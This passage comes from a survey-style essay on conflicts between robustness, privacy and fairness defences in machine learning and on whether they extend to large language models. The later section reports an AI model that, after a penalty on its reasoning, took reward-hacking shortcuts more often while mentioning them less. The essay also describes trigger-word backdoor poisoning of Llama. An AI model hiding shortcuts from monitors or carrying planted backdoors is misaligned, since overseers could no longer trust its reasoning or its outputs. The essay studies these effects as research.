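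Both predictions succeeded, but the method depends heavily on judgement. The survey lists six factors relevant to how adversarial training affects the risk of membership inference. Four of them, including reliance on stable features and distance from the boundary, point to a lower risk, but the observed risk is higher. The method gives the right answer only if an expert gives one factor, the difference between the model's outputs on training records and on other records, more weight than those four combined. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework identifies correlations rather than causes and that predictions need expert knowledge.

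### Finding out who was in the training data

An adversarially trained network has to shape its decision boundary around individual training examples to resist attacks on them, which gives some examples more influence on its outputs. Robust networks also tend to have a larger gap between their accuracy on training data and on new data.

A simple attack exploits that gap by guessing that a record was in the training data whenever the model classifies it correctly. If half of the records the attacker sees were in the training data, the attacker is right with probability

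$$\frac12+\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{train}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}}{2}$$

Suppose an attacker is trying to tell which images a model was trained on, and half of the images they test are training images. If an ordinary model is 99% accurate on training images and 90% on new ones, an attacker who guesses "training data" whenever the model is correct will be right 54.5% of the time. Now suppose a robust model resists attacks on 95% of its training images but on only 50% of new ones. An attacker who alters each image to try to fool the model, and guesses "training data" if the model still gets it right, will be right 72.5% of the time. If the defence improved only on training images, these guesses would become more accurate.

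The formula roughly matches a real case. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, deliberately overfitted an image classifier so that its accuracy was 94.2% on training data and 76.8% on test data. For these accuracies, the formula gives a success rate of 58.7% for the simple attack. Their more sophisticated attack was right 60.7% of the time. A well-trained classifier of celebrity faces was not vulnerable.

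The conflict between robustness and privacy comes partly from a shortage of data. According to Duddu and colleagues' survey, Jamie Hayes and colleagues proved that a larger training set reduces overfitting and thus the risk of membership inference. Increasing the network's capacity increases both, but adversarial training needs a high capacity to work.

Some conflicts between robustness and privacy would remain even with more data. For example, adversarially trained networks have clearer gradients, which help an attacker reconstruct recognisable training images.

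### Unequal robustness across classes

Philipp Benz and colleagues studied a second side effect of adversarial training, that it protects some classes much better than others. The survey reports that this gap grows when the training attacks are stronger and the data contain many rare classes. In the experiments it covers, changing the size of the training set, the network's design or the optimisation method made no difference to the gap.

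An example with a single cut-off shows how this can happen. Suppose that 90 pictures of a common class lie at position 0 on a line and 10 pictures of a rare class lie at 1.5. A cut-off at 0.75 classifies all of them correctly. If an attacker can move each picture by 1, the common class is safe only when the cut-off is above 1, and the rare class only when it is below 0.5. No cut-off protects both, so adversarial training protects the common class, which has more pictures. With a cut-off at 1.2, the model still classifies every unaltered picture correctly, but its accuracy under attack is 90% overall, with 100% for the common class and zero for the rare one.

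If the attacker could move each picture by only 0.7, the original cut-off at 0.75 would protect both classes. The conflict therefore depends on how large a change the developer wants to protect against, which fits the finding that stronger attacks during training widen the gap.

The obvious remedy is to reweight the samples. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) lists several methods that add weights for minority groups or weaker classes to adversarial training. In the example, giving each rare picture 10 times the weight would move the cut-off below 0.5, which protects the rare class and exposes the common one. Real classes contain easy and hard pictures, so intermediate weights can spread the errors more evenly. But where the classes are too close together, changing the weights only shifts errors from one class to the other.

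Unequal robustness across classes such as "cat" isn't necessarily unfair to anyone, because these classes aren't groups of people. But the conflict also extends to sensitive groups. Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the training data, whereas fairness training brings it closer. One reason fairness training does this is that a network often has to memorise some records from a small group to perform equally well on that group. Memorised records tend to lie near the boundary, where a small change can alter the decision.

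### Combining defences

Testing every combination of defences takes a lot of computation, so Duddu, Zhang and Asokan devised a quick check called Def\Con. If two defences act at different stages, it checks whether the first relies on a weakness that the second removes. For example, a developer can watermark a model by training it to give odd answers to a few secret inputs, so that those answers can later prove who owns it. Adversarial training tends to erase them. If both defences act at the same stage, Def\Con predicts a conflict whenever the second changes the whole model or dataset, because it may override the first.

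Def\Con achieved a balanced accuracy of 90% on eight combinations of defences from earlier work, compared with 40% for a simple rule that allows one defence per stage. Its designers had refined it using earlier work, so 30 new combinations provide a better test. On those, Def\Con scored 86% and the simple rule scored 36%. These experiments covered two image datasets. Def\Con does not account for how much accuracy a combination loses, so two defences can pass its check and still produce a model too inaccurate to be useful.

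*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that runs combinations of defences instead of predicting how they will interact. The study began with 35 published defences but excluded 21 before trying any combinations, because 11 had no public code, four were for tabular data, and six had bugs that could not be fixed. The experiments used 11 of the remaining 14 and covered more than 700 combinations on CIFAR-10.

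Def\Con compares its results with earlier studies for 15 pairs of defences. Its results agree with at least one study on 13 pairs and contradict at least one on three. In one of the contradictions, Def\Con predicts that adversarial training and explanations are compatible, but Sharma and colleagues found that the explanations became less accurate. Their study used a different explanation method and network, so both results may be right in their own settings.

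The stage at which a defence acts also mattered. Removing outliers before adversarial training improved both defences, but repairing the model for the same purpose after adversarial training caused a conflict. Order within a stage could matter too. When adversarial training followed, removing outliers before adding a watermark preserved the watermark much better than removing them afterwards. This may be because the examples that make up a watermark look like outliers. These results all come from one small network and one dataset, and each defence kept its original optimiser, so some of the apparent conflicts may be between optimisers.

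### When the size of the attack changes the answer

Amulet, a software library by Waheed and colleagues, measures how one defence affects many risks. In one of their experiments, a defence helped with a problem it was not designed for. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model, on 67,349 labelled sentences, some of which an attacker had altered. The attacker had added a meaningless trigger word to these sentences and given them a chosen label, so that the model would later give that label to any sentence with the trigger.

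| Altered sentences | Attack success, ordinary training | Strict private training | Looser private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |

Private training limits the influence of each training sentence, so a few altered sentences can't achieve much. But thousands that push the model in the same direction can still add up. A researcher would therefore conclude that privacy protects against this attack after testing only 67 altered sentences, but not after testing only 3,367. Strict private training also lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 7.6 percentage points.

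Other results were less clear. Adversarial training raised an attacker's accuracy at inferring race from 58.6% to 60.6% on census data, an increase Waheed and colleagues regard as negligible. On a face dataset, the attacker's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 72.4% and then fell to 67.8% as the training attacks became stronger.

They also suggest that adversarial training may make a model easier to steal, because a copy trained on the model's outputs agreed with it more often when the model had been trained against stronger attacks. On the face data, agreement rose from 88% to nearly 100%, but the original model's accuracy fell from 81% to 66%. The original may have become easier to copy because it had become cruder. In a separate experiment by the same group, copies of undefended models agreed with the originals on 99% of census records and 95% of faces, so it isn't clear that the defence increased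 the risk.

### Many equally accurate models

Robustness and privacy can conflict even when the training method stays the same. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Rashomon sets, which are sets of models that are almost equally accurate on the same data but make different mistakes.

A single simple model is good for privacy. Hsu and colleagues proved that the information a decision tree contains about its training data grows at most in proportion to the number of leaves times the logarithm of the number of features. But simple models are also fragile. If a list of rules begins "if the background is blue, answer turtle", an attacker can get any tortoise classified as a turtle by changing one feature, the background colour.

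With a set of models, the developer can switch to another one after an attack. How much this helps depends on how often the replacement f disagrees with the attacked model f̂ on the attacked inputs:

$$\big|\mathrm{err}(f)-\mathrm{err}(\hat f)\big|\ \le\ P\big[f(x')\neq \hat f(x')\big]$$

If the attack gives the first model an error rate of 90%, a replacement that disagrees with it on 10% of the attacked inputs still has an error rate of at least 80%. A replacement can do well only if it disagrees with the first model on many of those inputs. In experiments with decision trees, the trees that differed most from the attacked one were the most robust to the attack.

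The same differences help an attacker reconstruct the training data. Hsu and colleagues trained trees on 100 records and gave an attacker up to 200 of the trees. The attacker reconstructed the records more accurately from trees that differed a lot than from similar ones, because each different tree supplies new information. An organisation could keep its spare models secret, but it exposes another one every time it switches. So diversity among models with nearly the same accuracy protects against one attack but assists another.

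### Rare examples and noise

Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* that much of the conflict comes from treating all unusual data alike. They distinguish rare classes, unusual but valid examples within a class, and noise such as wrong labels. Fairness requires a model to memorise the valid examples, because it may have only a few records of some kinds of people, while privacy and robustness require it to suppress noise. Methods that suppress everything unusual therefore discard examples that fairness needs.

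The memorisation score can't separate valid rare examples from mislabelled ones. A correctly labelled photograph of a rare turtle might score 0.65, and so might a photograph of a tortoise mislabelled as a turtle. Removing the first makes the model worse at recognising that species, while removing the second makes it better. Li and colleagues describe possible ways to tell them apart. For instance, separately trained models should disagree little on valid rare examples, and accuracy on those examples should drop only slightly under attack.

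Better sorting would reduce the conflict between fairness and privacy but not eliminate it. The valid records that a model has to memorise are also the ones an attacker can most easily detect in the training data. A patient with a rare condition may get a better diagnosis because the model memorised a similar patient's record, but this puts the similar patient's privacy at risk. Li and colleagues add that memorising unusual examples can reduce adversarial robustness even when the examples are valid.

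### Opposite settings of one formula

Methods with the same form can work against each other, most clearly in sample reweighting. Outlier removal sets the weight α to 0 for suspicious examples, while fairness methods raise α for groups on which the model does badly. Both respond to examples that don't fit the general pattern, so outlier removal can discard the same examples that a fairness method would emphasise.

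In the earlier example with 95 majority and 5 minority examples, weighting the groups equally sets α to 10 for each minority example. A defence that removes the 5% of examples with the highest loss sets α to 0 for those same examples. The average loss then falls from 0.195 to 0.1, and the model appears to have improved because the average no longer includes the examples it handles worst. The survey of defence combinations by Duddu and colleagues reports that outlier removal flags too many minority records in practice, and that researchers have corrected this by taking group membership into account when scoring outliers.

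The shared formula makes that correction easy to write down and lets a developer put both aims into one objective. But it can't show whether five high-loss records are an attacker's work or the only data about a small group of patients. Defences conflict when one treats such records as an attack and another treats them as patient data, or when they require incompatible changes to the same decision boundary, as with the two classes that no cut-off could protect.

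## Does the claim hold for large language models?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and they or others then adapt it to particular tasks. Liu and colleagues predicted in 2023 that the three schemes would also apply to this adaptation. The formulas do apply, and some methods built on them work. But reinforcement learning fits the template badly, and one effective way to reduce bias in language models edits a finished network without further training.

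### Fine-tuning, adapters and soft prompts

The prediction is based on the observation that three common ways of adapting a model are all forms of ERM. Fine-tuning keeps training a model's parameters on examples of the new task. An adapter is a small set of new parameters inside the network, which developers train while the original parameters stay frozen. A soft prompt is a list of trainable numbers placed before the input as if it were text. A soft prompt of 20 vectors with 4,096 numbers each has only 81,920 parameters, even if the model has billions.

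| Technique | Prediction in the ERM formula | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | f(x; θ) | All parameters θ, starting from their pretrained values |
| Adapter | f(x; Θ, θ) | The new parameters θ, while the pretrained parameters Θ stay frozen |
| Soft prompt | f(p(x; θ); Θ) | The parameters θ of p, which adds the prompt to the input |

All three techniques minimise an average loss, so a developer can subtract a second model's loss, replace inputs with their worst allowed versions, or weight the examples. *1000 Ideas for Your Next Trustworthy Machine Learning Paper* concludes that these schemes "seamlessly extend" to large models and gives two examples. Adversarial soft-prompt tuning, which classifies the sentiment of texts from several domains, is DANN with a soft prompt as the trained part. Auto-Debias searches for prompts that bring out a language model's bias, then adds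 a consistency term to remove it. The search corresponds to the attack in worst-case augmentation. Both methods existed before the paper, so they illustrate the extension but don't confirm a prediction.

The ERM formula also leaves out the starting point, which is what distinguishes fine-tuning from ordinary training. In the earlier linear model with three parameters, the training examples never changed the third one. If pretraining had set it to 5, it would stay at 5 after fine-tuning, however the examples were weighted. A spurious association from pretraining can survive in the same way if the new examples don't involve it. Freezing parameters adds another limit, because a soft prompt can remove information about a domain from the representation only if it can change how the frozen network encodes that domain.

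Much of current practice, such as writing "ignore the applicant's gender" into a prompt, involves no training objective. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, lists five kinds of mitigation: training, safeguards while the model runs, monitoring after launch, AI control and restricted access. Of these, the template can help with training. Liu and colleagues chose to concentrate on making models "inherently" more trustworthy, and their equations leave out methods in which a model writes out reasons for its answers.

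### Training on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people ranking several answers to the same prompt. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model r, which gives each answer a score. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. This is ordinary ERM, so all three schemes apply to the reward model. The language model itself then trains on a different objective:

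$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π₀ is the same probability before this stage of training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. (The formula in the survey omits the logarithm.)

The model generates the answers, so the data change as θ changes, which is a problem for the template. Suppose that an accurate answer scores 1 and a flattering one scores 2. A model that flatters 10% of the time has an average score of 1.1. If training raises that share to 90%, the average rises to 1.9, although neither answer's score has changed. The average rises because the examples change, whereas ERM improves a model's predictions on fixed examples.

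A single training step can still resemble sample reweighting, because common algorithms weight each sampled answer by its reward. But the next step uses new answers, so theorems that assume a fixed data distribution don't cover the whole process. A simpler method samples many answers, keeps those with the highest scores and fine-tunes on them. Liu and colleagues class this as sample weighting, with α equal to 1 or 0, and that description fits within each round.

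They call RLHF "complementary" to their equations. They think it suits aims that are hard to define mathematically, such as politeness, while statistical methods suit robustness and fairness. Evaluations they cite found that RLHF made models more truthful and less toxic but did not reduce bias towards social groups. Reinforcement learning has since become central to training models that reason at length, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers still have a limited understanding of how it contributes to safety.

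### When the second model fails but the information remains

Concept erasure removes information about an attribute, such as gender, from a model's representation. Fairness researchers use it to prevent a model from relying on the attribute, and interpretability researchers use it to test whether a model does. One erasure method, domain-adversarial training, trains the model so that a second model cannot predict the attribute from the representation. However, the representation may still contain information about the attribute even when the second model fails to predict it.

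Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small networks on tasks such as predicting whether a tweet was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. They used gradient reversal to hide the tweeter's race, gender or age. In the sentiment task, the accuracy of the second model, which was trained alongside the network to predict race, fell to 49.0%, about the same as guessing. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier, with the same design and on the same data, to recover race from the representations. It was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets the network had never seen.

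| Task and hidden attribute | Attribute recovered, ordinary training | Attribute recovered, adversarial training | Task accuracy, ordinary training | Task accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% | 72.5% |

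Adversarial training always removed some of the information but never all of it. The theory of domain-adversarial training assumes the best possible second model, but in practice the second model is only as good as training has made it so far, and the main network is still being trained against it. Larger second models, higher values of λ and several second models at once all helped somewhat, but none removed everything. The race labels came from dialect, so race was unusually easy to predict from the text, but gender and age leaked too.

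### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a way to remove an attribute without an adversary. They proved that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, for any convex loss, exactly when every group has the same average representation. So it is enough to make the averages equal. For two groups, their method changes a representation v to

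$$v'=v-m\,\frac{m^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu)}{m^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}m}$$

where m is the difference between the two groups' averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the representation vary together. The direction m is the "linear direction" for the attribute. The fraction estimates how far each representation lies along it because of the attribute, and the formula subtracts that amount. Among all linear edits that make the averages equal, this one has the smallest average squared change.

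Suppose a representation of a job applicant has two numbers. The first is the applicant's experience plus 1 for a woman or minus 1 for a man, and the second is experience alone. There are equal numbers of women and men, and experience has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 in both groups. The average representations of women and men therefore differ by m = (2, 0). The simplest way to erase gender is to set the first number to 0 for everyone, which turns a woman's (1.5, 0.5) into (0, 0.5). LEACE gives (0.5, 0.5), because it uses the second number to calculate how much of the first comes from gender and subtracts only that part. The average squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for the simpler edit.

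An earlier method, RLACE, connects this to domain-adversarial training. According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), RLACE sets a linear predictor of the attribute against a linear transformation of fixed maximum rank. This is domain-adversarial training with a linear second model and a main network that can only remove a few directions. LEACE replaces the adversarial training with a formula, and was about 100 times faster than RLACE in Belrose and colleagues' test. It also replaces the task loss with a requirement to change the representation as little as possible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a newer method, SPLINCE, that takes the task into account again by preserving the representation's covariance with the task label.

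Activation steering, which adds or subtracts a direction while a model runs, belongs to the same family. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering to erase a concept is a special case of LEACE in which the activations average to zero, have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Σ is then the identity matrix, and the formula removes the part of v that points along m.

### What LEACE leaves behind

An attribute can still be detectable when the group averages are equal. Suppose a linear score is always 0 for one group, and for the other it is 1 for three-quarters of people and −3 for the rest. Both groups average 0, so LEACE would leave the score unchanged. But a cut-off at 0.5 accepts 75% of the second group and nobody from the first, which violates demographic parity. A nonlinear rule can identify the groups perfectly by checking whether the score is 0. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that protecting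 against every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information is intractable, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

Two groups can also have the same average overall but different averages within a class. Suppose one number in a representation is 1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons, with equal numbers of each. Women and men both average 0, but among nurses the number is enough to tell women from men. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure over the whole population from erasure within each class of the task. This is the same as the distinction between marginal and label-conditional alignment.

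A test by Belrose and colleagues may show the effect in BERT. They erased gender from its representations of short biographies, then used the representations to predict each person's profession. Within a profession, the typical gap between how often the classifier recognised it for women and for men fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. The edit protected against predicting gender, whereas this measure of fairness compares women and men within a profession.

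The interpretability experiment used the same edit to test whether language models depend on parts of speech. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb", from every layer of several models. In the largest LLaMA model they tested, the error in predicting text rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte. Erasing random directions left it at 0.62, so the model depended on parts of speech. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.16 and would have exaggerated the dependence, because it also damaged unrelated information. Here fairness and interpretability share a method and the theorem behind it, a closer connection than the survey's formula for interpretability provides.

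### Editing activations to reduce hiring bias

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied a related edit to hiring. They gave language models résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. In simple tests, these instructions kept differences in interview rates close to zero. Differences of up to 12 percentage points appeared when they added details about a real company or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. All the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

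Karvonen and Marks averaged the model's activations over made-up texts about Black people and over similar texts about white people. They found a direction for race by subtracting one average from the other and scaling the result by how much each activation normally varies, and they found a direction for gender the same way. As the model read a résumé, they moved its activations at every layer and every position in the text to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. If the groups' averages along the race direction were 4 and 2, every activation would move to 3 along that direction.

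Editing four open models reduced the differences to under 1 percentage point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, although the directions came from texts that stated race or implied it through names. General ability fell only slightly. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by 0.1 and 0.5 points for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma 3 models. Setting the directions to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

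This is a successful transfer from interpretability to fairness, but the three schemes don't predict it. The edit has the same aim as domain-adversarial training, but it doesn't use a second model or train the network. Karvonen and Marks measured decisions but didn't test whether race was still recoverable, so some information about race may remain in a form that doesn't affect the answer. Their tests covered only two racial groups and two genders, and usually left out detailed job descriptions.

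### Adversarial training on activations

Worst-case augmentation suits images better than text, because a developer can change a pixel by 1% but not a word. One solution is to alter the activations inside the network:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|u\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(g(f_k(x_i;\theta)+u;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The vector u is the alteration, and g is the part of the network after layer k. For a language model, y might be a safe answer, so the model learns to give it even when something has disturbed its internal state.

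The template fits large language models well, because the only change the formula needs is where the alteration is made. Liu and colleagues cite a method that made language models more robust by altering the numbers that represent words. Another method in their survey combines two of the schemes. It alters a representation until a domain classifier assigns it to the wrong domain, then trains the model to treat the original and altered versions alike.

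Training a model to resist altered activations can protect against failures for which nobody has yet found a prompt. But some altered activations may not correspond to any possible text, and learning to resist those could make the model less capable for no benefit. The limit ε on the size of the alterations is also harder to choose than for images, because people can't judge a list of activations by eye as they can judge whether an altered picture still shows a stop sign.

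### A penalty that made reasoning less informative

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of unwanted behaviour. This reasoning is an incomplete record even when the model is under no pressure to hide anything. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which changing the signal of race or gender reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, and the model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

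Training can make such omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

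According to passages from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the 61% is a fall in how often words related to shortcuts appeared in the reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, and the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The run was small and not part of any released model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the fall.

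The penalty resembles domain-adversarial training, with the written reasoning as the representation and the shortcut as the attribute to remove. Removing an attribute from a representation prevents a network from using it only if everything that affects the answer passes through that representation. DANN meets this condition because its prediction layers receive only the representation. A language model also has internal activations that never appear in its written reasoning, so it can leave a shortcut out of the text and still use it. A formula used to improve fairness can therefore make a language model harder to monitor.

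### Do trust scores rise together?

If one weakness caused all these failures, models that do well on one kind of trustworthiness should tend to do well on the others. Binkyte and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had studied trade-offs between these kinds less in large pretrained models than in traditional ones. One example they give is that efforts to make image generators show more diverse people led to historically inaccurate pictures. Several studies have since compared scores across models.

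*aiXamine* (2026) calculated correlations among nine kinds of score from more than 5,000 test results. Models that were better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, tended to answer fewer harmless requests (correlation −0.39). Privacy scores correlated only weakly with the other scores, averaging 0.13 in absolute value.

*Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found a more positive pattern in models that handle both images and text. General ability and total trust score correlated at 0.69, so ability accounted for about 48% of the variation in trust. Truthfulness, avoiding toxic content and awareness of privacy were somewhat correlated with one another, possibly because all three depend on perceiving the image accurately. But the companies that build the most capable models often also do the most safety training, so the scores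 could rise together for that reason alone.

Comparing versions of one model avoids some of this confusion. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) reports scores for Gemma-1.1-7B and five pruned versions, made smaller by deleting some of the model's connections. All five scored lower than the original on ethics, privacy and robustness. Four also scored lower on fairness, but the fifth rose from 44.7% to 54.5%, even though its ethics score fell from 82.2% to 74.9% and its privacy score from 60.1% to 52.7%. Damaging a network often lowers several scores at once, as a general loss of ability would, but fairness can still rise.

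Some negative correlations may come from the tests themselves. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* points out that a common test of whether written reasoning is faithful conflicts with robustness. Researchers alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. If they insert a mistake and the model still answers correctly, its reasoning is scored as less faithful, even though a robust model should recover from mistakes.

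## Which parts of trustworthy machine learning resist the unification?

Privacy, model theft and measures of uncertainty do not fit the unification, and neither do the parts of fairness and explanation that depend on people and institutions. The three schemes all choose the parameters of one model by minimising a loss on its training data. The topics that do not fit concern other questions, such as what the model would have been without one person's record, or what a customer can do about a wrong decision. Liu and colleagues left most of these topics out of their survey, but official definitions of trustworthy AI include several of them. *Engineering Trustworthy AI* (Pfau and Jung, 2024) lists seven European Union requirements, including privacy, human oversight and accountability.

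### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the output of an algorithm can depend on any one record. Let A be a randomised training algorithm, and let S and S′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set T of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[A(S)\in T]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in T]+\delta$$

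Here ε is the strength of the guarantee, not the size of an attack, and smaller values mean more privacy. Suppose δ = 0 and an attacker thinks the training data is equally likely to have contained a certain patient's record or someone else's in its place. No analysis of the trained model can make the attacker more than 52.5% sure of either answer if ε is 0.1, or 73% sure if ε is 1. Developers usually achieve such guarantees by adding random noise to the gradients during training.

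The definition of differential privacy contains no loss, label or prediction. It compares the probabilities of outcomes over many possible training runs, so nobody can tell from a model's parameters whether the algorithm that trained it was private, because a non-private algorithm could have produced the same parameters.

A training procedure without randomness can't be differentially private unless it ignores the data. Suppose S and S′ lead to different models, and let T contain only the model from S. The left side of the inequality is then 1 and the right side is δ, so the condition fails for any δ below 1. For the procedure to be private, two datasets that differ in one record must therefore lead to the same model. So must any two datasets of the same size, since replacing records one at a time can turn one into the other. A procedure that exactly minimises any of the three formulas thus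 violates differential privacy whenever the data affect the result. A developer can add noise while training on any of these formulas, but no choice of domain label, allowed alteration or example weight guarantees privacy.

Binkyte and colleagues count privacy as a kind of invariance but note that it concerns changes to the training dataset, while fairness and robustness concern changes at the time of use.

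### Theorems that link privacy to robustness

Privacy is much more closely related to robust statistics, which studies how to estimate a quantity when someone has corrupted part of the data. Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei observed in 2009 that both fields require outputs that change little when a few records change. Their general method for turning robust estimators into private ones usually added more error than necessary. Two groups independently found a better conversion, described in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) and *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023).

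For each possible answer t, let len(S;t) be the smallest number of records that someone would have to change to make the robust estimator return t. The private algorithm picks an answer at random, with

$$\Pr[t]\ \propto\ e^{-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{len}(S;t)/2}$$

Suppose a dataset contains the ages of 105 people, five of each age from 30 to 50, and the estimator is the median, which is 40. Moving the median to 41 requires changing three records, and moving it to 42 requires changing eight. With ε = 1, the private algorithm returns 40 about 67% of the time, and 39, 40 or 41 about 97% of the time. Replacing one record changes each len by at most 1, so each exponential changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and so does their sum. Each probability is an exponential divided by that sum, so it changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The mean would work poorly as the estimator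 because changing one record can move it anywhere, which would make all answers almost equally likely.

Asi and colleagues proved that, for estimates with few dimensions, the lowest possible error under privacy level ε is essentially the same as when an attacker can corrupt about 1/ε records. The two problems share a theorem in the full sense, because an optimal solution to one gives an optimal solution to the other. The conversion may take too long to compute, but Hopkins and colleagues found efficient versions for some important problems, including estimating the mean and covariance of Gaussian data.

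Privacy provides some robustness. If changing one record can multiply the probability of a bad answer by at most e^ε, then changing k records can multiply it by at most e^(kε). An algorithm with ε = 0.1 that fails 1% of the time will fail at most 7.4% of the time after an attacker changes 20 records. Researchers still use this connection to predict what private algorithms can achieve. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) starts from a suspected limit on robust estimation, derives the limit it would imply for private estimation, and finds that this matches a term in its own analysis.

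Privacy and robustness still differ as requirements. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) notes that privacy has to hold for every dataset, while robustness only makes sense for data from some assumed distribution. Privacy also has to hide changes to ordinary records, not just outliers. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies how many samples a test needs to decide which of two distributions produced some data. For a private test, that number changes smoothly with the privacy level, but for a robust test, a tiny increase in corruption can raise it greatly. This seemed to contradict earlier work showing that the two kinds of test are equivalent up to constant factors. The paper resolves the apparent contradiction by tracking how converting each kind of test into the other changes the number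 of samples needed.

### Treating an image as a database

The robustness in these theorems is robustness to corrupted training data, but differential privacy can also protect against altered test images. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, treat an image as the dataset and its pixels as the records. Their defence, PixelDP, adds noise inside the network and averages the score of each class over many runs. If A_k(x) is the noisy score of the predicted class k, and the scores are differentially private with respect to small changes in the pixels, no such change can alter the prediction when

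$$\mathbb E[A_k(x)]\ >\ e^{2\varepsilon}\max_{i\ne k}\mathbb E[A_i(x)]+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

Suppose "turtle" has an average score of 0.8, "tortoise" has 0.2, and δ is 0. With ε = 0.5, the right side is 0.54, so the prediction is safe. With ε = 0.7, it is 0.81, which exceeds 0.8, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Adversarial training can't offer this kind of guarantee for a large network. PixelDP keeps the original loss and gets its guarantee from the noise, so it solves the same problem without worst-case augmentation. But it doesn't protect anyone's privacy. The theorem applies to both robustness and privacy, but Lecuyer and colleagues call their use of differential privacy "orthogonal" to protecting the training set, since changing a few pixels in a test image is different from removing a patient's record from the training data.

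### Attacks on the training data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training examples. If θ̂(D) is the set of parameters that training produces from a dataset D, the attacker tries to solve

$$\max_{D'}\ L\big(\hat\theta(D')\big)\quad\text{where } D' \text{ differs from } D \text{ in at most } k \text{ examples}$$

and L is the later error that the attacker wants to increase. In worst-case augmentation, the attacker responds to the model's current parameters. In poisoning, the attacker moves first and training responds, so a researcher may have to train a new model to find out how well a single attack works.

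Some defences, such as outlier removal, can be written as sample reweighting. A trimmed estimator discards the k examples whose removal leaves the lowest loss on the rest. For example, if nine thermometers read 10 degrees and an attacker makes a tenth thermometer read 1,000, the mean is 109, but the trimmed estimate with k = 1 is 10. Distributionally robust optimisation would give the false reading extra weight because its loss is the highest.

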